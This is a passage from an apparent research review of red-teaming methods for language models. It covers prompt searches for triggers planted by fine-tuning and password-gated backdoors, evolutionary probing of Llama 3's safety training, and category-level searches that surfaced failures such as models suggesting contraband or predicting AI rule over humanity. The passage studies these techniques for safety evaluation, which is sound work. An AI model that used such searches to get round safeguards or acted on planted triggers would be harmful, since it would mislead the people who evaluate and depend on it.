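| Finance, Gemma | 0.95 | 0.73 | 11% | 61% | 53% |
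| Finance, OLMo | 0.88 | 0.93 | 8% | 50% | 25% |

The fine-tuned Gemma had a danger score of 0.75, but the original Gemma, which had never seen the reckless examples, scored 0.94. By this measure, the search had found no sign of the fine-tuning. All 18 prompts contained explicit requests for wrong or misleading advice among their unreadable tokens, and a model that follows instructions will often comply. Without the original model for comparison, the score of 0.75 would have looked like proof that the search had recovered the hidden recklessness.

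The stricter measure gives a different result. The original models' dangerous answers were rarely believable, while the fine-tuned Gemma and OLMo often gave short, plausible bad advice in the style of their training data. Because the prompts were the same, this difference must come from the fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes chose the stricter measure only after seeing the search results, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but a gap of 5 to 71 percent is hard to attribute to the choice of measure.

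Another of their comparisons points more specifically to the reckless examples. They trained some models on the same data with a method called GRAFT, which stores what the model learns from harmful examples in separate weights and then deletes those weights. On sports, the search produced believable dangerous advice in at most 2 percent of the GRAFT-trained OLMo's answers, against 42 percent for the hidden-token version. The GRAFT model's answers were mostly coherent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

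Even so, the search never found the planted trigger. Africa and Holmes compared the models' internal states under the found prompts with their state under the hidden token. The found prompts produced states no closer to that one than hand-typed prompts did. The control therefore links the behavior to a cause in training, but the search did not identify the token that training had tied it to.

On Qwen, the search failed against the hidden token in both tasks. The failure is informative on finance, where the same search worked well on the English-label version. It shows little on sports, where the search reached only 22 percent on the English-label version, even though a hand-typed prompt could raise that version's danger score 0.46 above the original model's.

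The original model is also a useful control for prompts written by hand. In another task, Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models to state unpopular artistic tastes, under a system prompt that asked for them. With that prompt, a judge rated 19.2 percent of the original Qwen's answers to general questions as misaligned, compared with 5.7 percent of the fine-tuned Qwen's. Without the prompt, the original Qwen's rate was zero. The fine-tuned model's misaligned answers under the prompt therefore don't show that training created a trigger.

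They also tested models that were supposed to be reckless only when the prompt contained a password. Misspelled versions of the password, and some wrong passwords, raised the danger score 0.14 to 0.55 above the original model's. This fits the result on model 2 in the competition, and it suggests that training on one string often makes related strings act as triggers too.

### Why this control is rare in gradient-free studies

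Africa and Holmes's search used gradients, but the control would work equally well with random search or a genetic algorithm. Gradient-free studies seldom include it, probably in part because many of them attack closed models, whose developers rarely offer access to versions from before safety training.

The control may also seem pointless in jailbreak studies. A model without refusal training answers most harmful requests anyway, so it would "fail" without any search, as the Qwen model did in tests by Anifer and colleagues. Researchers who only want to know whether refusals hold don't need to know what caused the failure. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore tested safety-trained chat models, and their results support a claim about vulnerability even without a control.

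Researchers need the control when they interpret their results as evidence of something the model learned, such as a hidden goal or a weakness specific to one company's training. For a closed model, a tester could at least run the search on an earlier version or on an open model of similar ability. This control is weaker because the two models will differ in many ways, as the four Gemma generations in Mitra's comparison do.

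### A fact about the model or about the search

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses evolution to study how a safety-trained model behaves, not just to get past its safety training. Its genetic program builds prompts for Llama 3 8B Instruct from phrases, blocks of tokens, separators and instructions. When a block of tokens repeatedly scores well, the program adds it to the pool of pieces that later prompts can use.

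The paper compares six pools of starting material and keeps everything else the same. A curated pool of 5,000 tokens yielded 40 reusable pieces, while a random pool of the same size yielded none. Most of the 40 were code and markup, such as function names. The paper interprets this as a sign that Llama 3's safety training interacts with what the model learned from code during its original training.

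This explanation could well be right, because safety training consists largely of conversations and so may affect the model less when a prompt looks like source code. The random pool's failure also fits this explanation. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 5,000 has about a 4 percent chance of including any particular token. If only 40 tokens were useful on their own, a random pool would miss all of them about 20 percent of the time. It would do even worse if the useful pieces required several particular tokens together.

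The other explanation is that the result reflects the makeup of the pool. A search can only promote pieces from its pool, so if most of the curated tokens came from code, most of the successful pieces would too, even if code had no special effect. The contrast between 40 and zero may also exaggerate the difference between the pools. Once the program promotes a piece, that piece can help other blocks in the same prompt score well and be promoted too, so the 40 successes aren't independent, and one early success might account for many of them.

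Two more experiments would help decide between these explanations. If code itself matters, a random sample of code tokens should do better than an equally large random sample of other tokens. If Llama 3's safety training is responsible, the same pieces should make much less difference to the version of Llama 3 without that training. The comparison of pools shows that the choice of starting material can determine whether an evolutionary search finds anything, but Llama 3's training is still only a hypothesized cause.

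### Searching for ordinary requests

Measuring a propensity directly takes many queries. If a model misbehaves on none of 102,400 ordinary requests, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. But a service that answers 100 million requests a day could have almost 3,000 failures a day at that rate.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to find such failures with fewer queries. They search for categories of requests, such as all requests in Chinese about family roles, instead of individual prompts. A category covers many different wordings, so a failure that appears throughout it is more likely to occur in real use.

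Rahn and colleagues trained one language model to propose categories of requests and another to write requests that fit a category, using 1.4 million requests that people had sent to chatbots or written for training data. For each of 12 principles, such as not supporting illegal behavior, they also trained a reward model to rate how badly an answer violates it. A category's score is the average rating of the target model's answers to 16 requests. The search needs only the target's text output. They compared two ways of running it.

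Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. It rewards categories that lead to bad answers and leaves the model that writes the requests unchanged, which helps to keep the requests realistic. Query-Category Iteration is closer to an evolutionary search:

1. Sample requests from random categories and keep the five that drew the worst answers.
2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what the five have in common, as a list of attributes. This list is the new category.
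3. Write new requests using different subsets of the attributes, along with some from random categories.
4. Keep the five worst of all the requests so far, and repeat.

Each method had 102,400 queries per run, as did a baseline that tried random categories. The table shows the average score of the best category for two of the four models in the main comparison. Higher scores mean worse violations, but scores for different principles aren't comparable.

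| Principle | Model | Random categories | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No AI supremacy | GPT-4.1 mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| No support for illegal acts | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| No support for illegal acts | GPT-4.1 mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
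| No religious discrimination | GPT-4.1 mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both searches beat random sampling in every setting. Reinforcement learning had the higher final score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and principle, while the iterative method improved faster with few queries.

These scores are still not propensities, because a request in the runs behind the table could ask for bad behavior outright. Rahn and colleagues say that many of the resulting categories looked like attempted jailbreaks. To find more surprising failures, they added a filter that gives the minimum score to requests that too openly invite a violation. With the filter, they found that GPT-4.1 mini often suggested contraband when users asked for useful items for surviving in prison, and that Claude Opus 4.1 suggested serious crimes when users asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial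 but legal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and all three open models tested (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B) also had failures of this kind.

The filtered results are examples, without a failure rate for each category, and some are debatable. When users asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote fondly about its childhood. This violates a principle against claiming a life history, but a user who wanted a first-person essay might be satisfied.

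A propensity also depends on how many requests fall into the category. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced categories with ten or more attributes. If each of ten attributes independently applied to one request in five, only about one request in ten million would have all of them, or about ten a day for the service with 100 million daily requests. A category with four such attributes would cover 160,000 requests a day. Real attributes aren't independent, but the 1.4 million collected requests could give a rough estimate of how common each category is.

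Categories offer clues about causes, since a tester can change one attribute at a time. Rahn and colleagues found that removing or changing attributes made violations less frequent. For example, Llama was far more likely to predict AI rule over humanity when questions about future technology were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. Rahn and colleagues suspect that training on many separate datasets taught the models accidental associations between such features and certain kinds of answer. They haven't tested this, which would require training a model on different data.

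### How much strange inputs matter

Rahn and colleagues describe prompt optimization as "strong but narrow", because it finds failures on highly tuned prompts that are unlikely to occur even in a very large deployment. Tests with planted behaviors strengthen this objection, since searches found strings that produced the planted outputs without being the planted triggers, and prompts that got bad advice by asking for it. With so many possible inputs, finding one that leads to a bad output may show more about the power of the search than about the model's tendencies.

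One reason to take strange inputs seriously is that attackers don't choose prompts at random from ordinary use. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that testing with a fixed set of attacks overestimates a model's robustness, because a real attacker adapts to the model. Once someone publishes a working string, others can copy it, so an input that had almost no chance of occurring can become common. An attacker who isn't the user can also deliver the string through a prompt injection.

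Strange inputs also matter because planted triggers can be strange. The trigger on model 2 was a mixture of digits and punctuation that no ordinary user would type. A search over categories of natural requests would have had almost no chance of finding it, however many queries it used, and the model would have seemed safe.

The disagreement over what a found output shows is largely about who chooses the inputs. If a model reads text from people who may want it to fail, the worst case matters, and a strange string that makes it fail is direct evidence of a security problem. A claim that the model tends to behave badly on its own needs evidence from ordinary requests, which most gradient-free searches that optimize suffixes don't provide.

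A tester who has found a vulnerability can sometimes learn whether the model also misbehaves in ordinary use by simplifying the prompt, removing or rewording one part at a time and sampling many answers after each change. If the behavior survives until the prompt is something people would plausibly write, the tester can measure how often it occurs in practice. If it disappears as soon as a single token changes, the finding remains a vulnerability, and training the model to resist that one string fixes very little.
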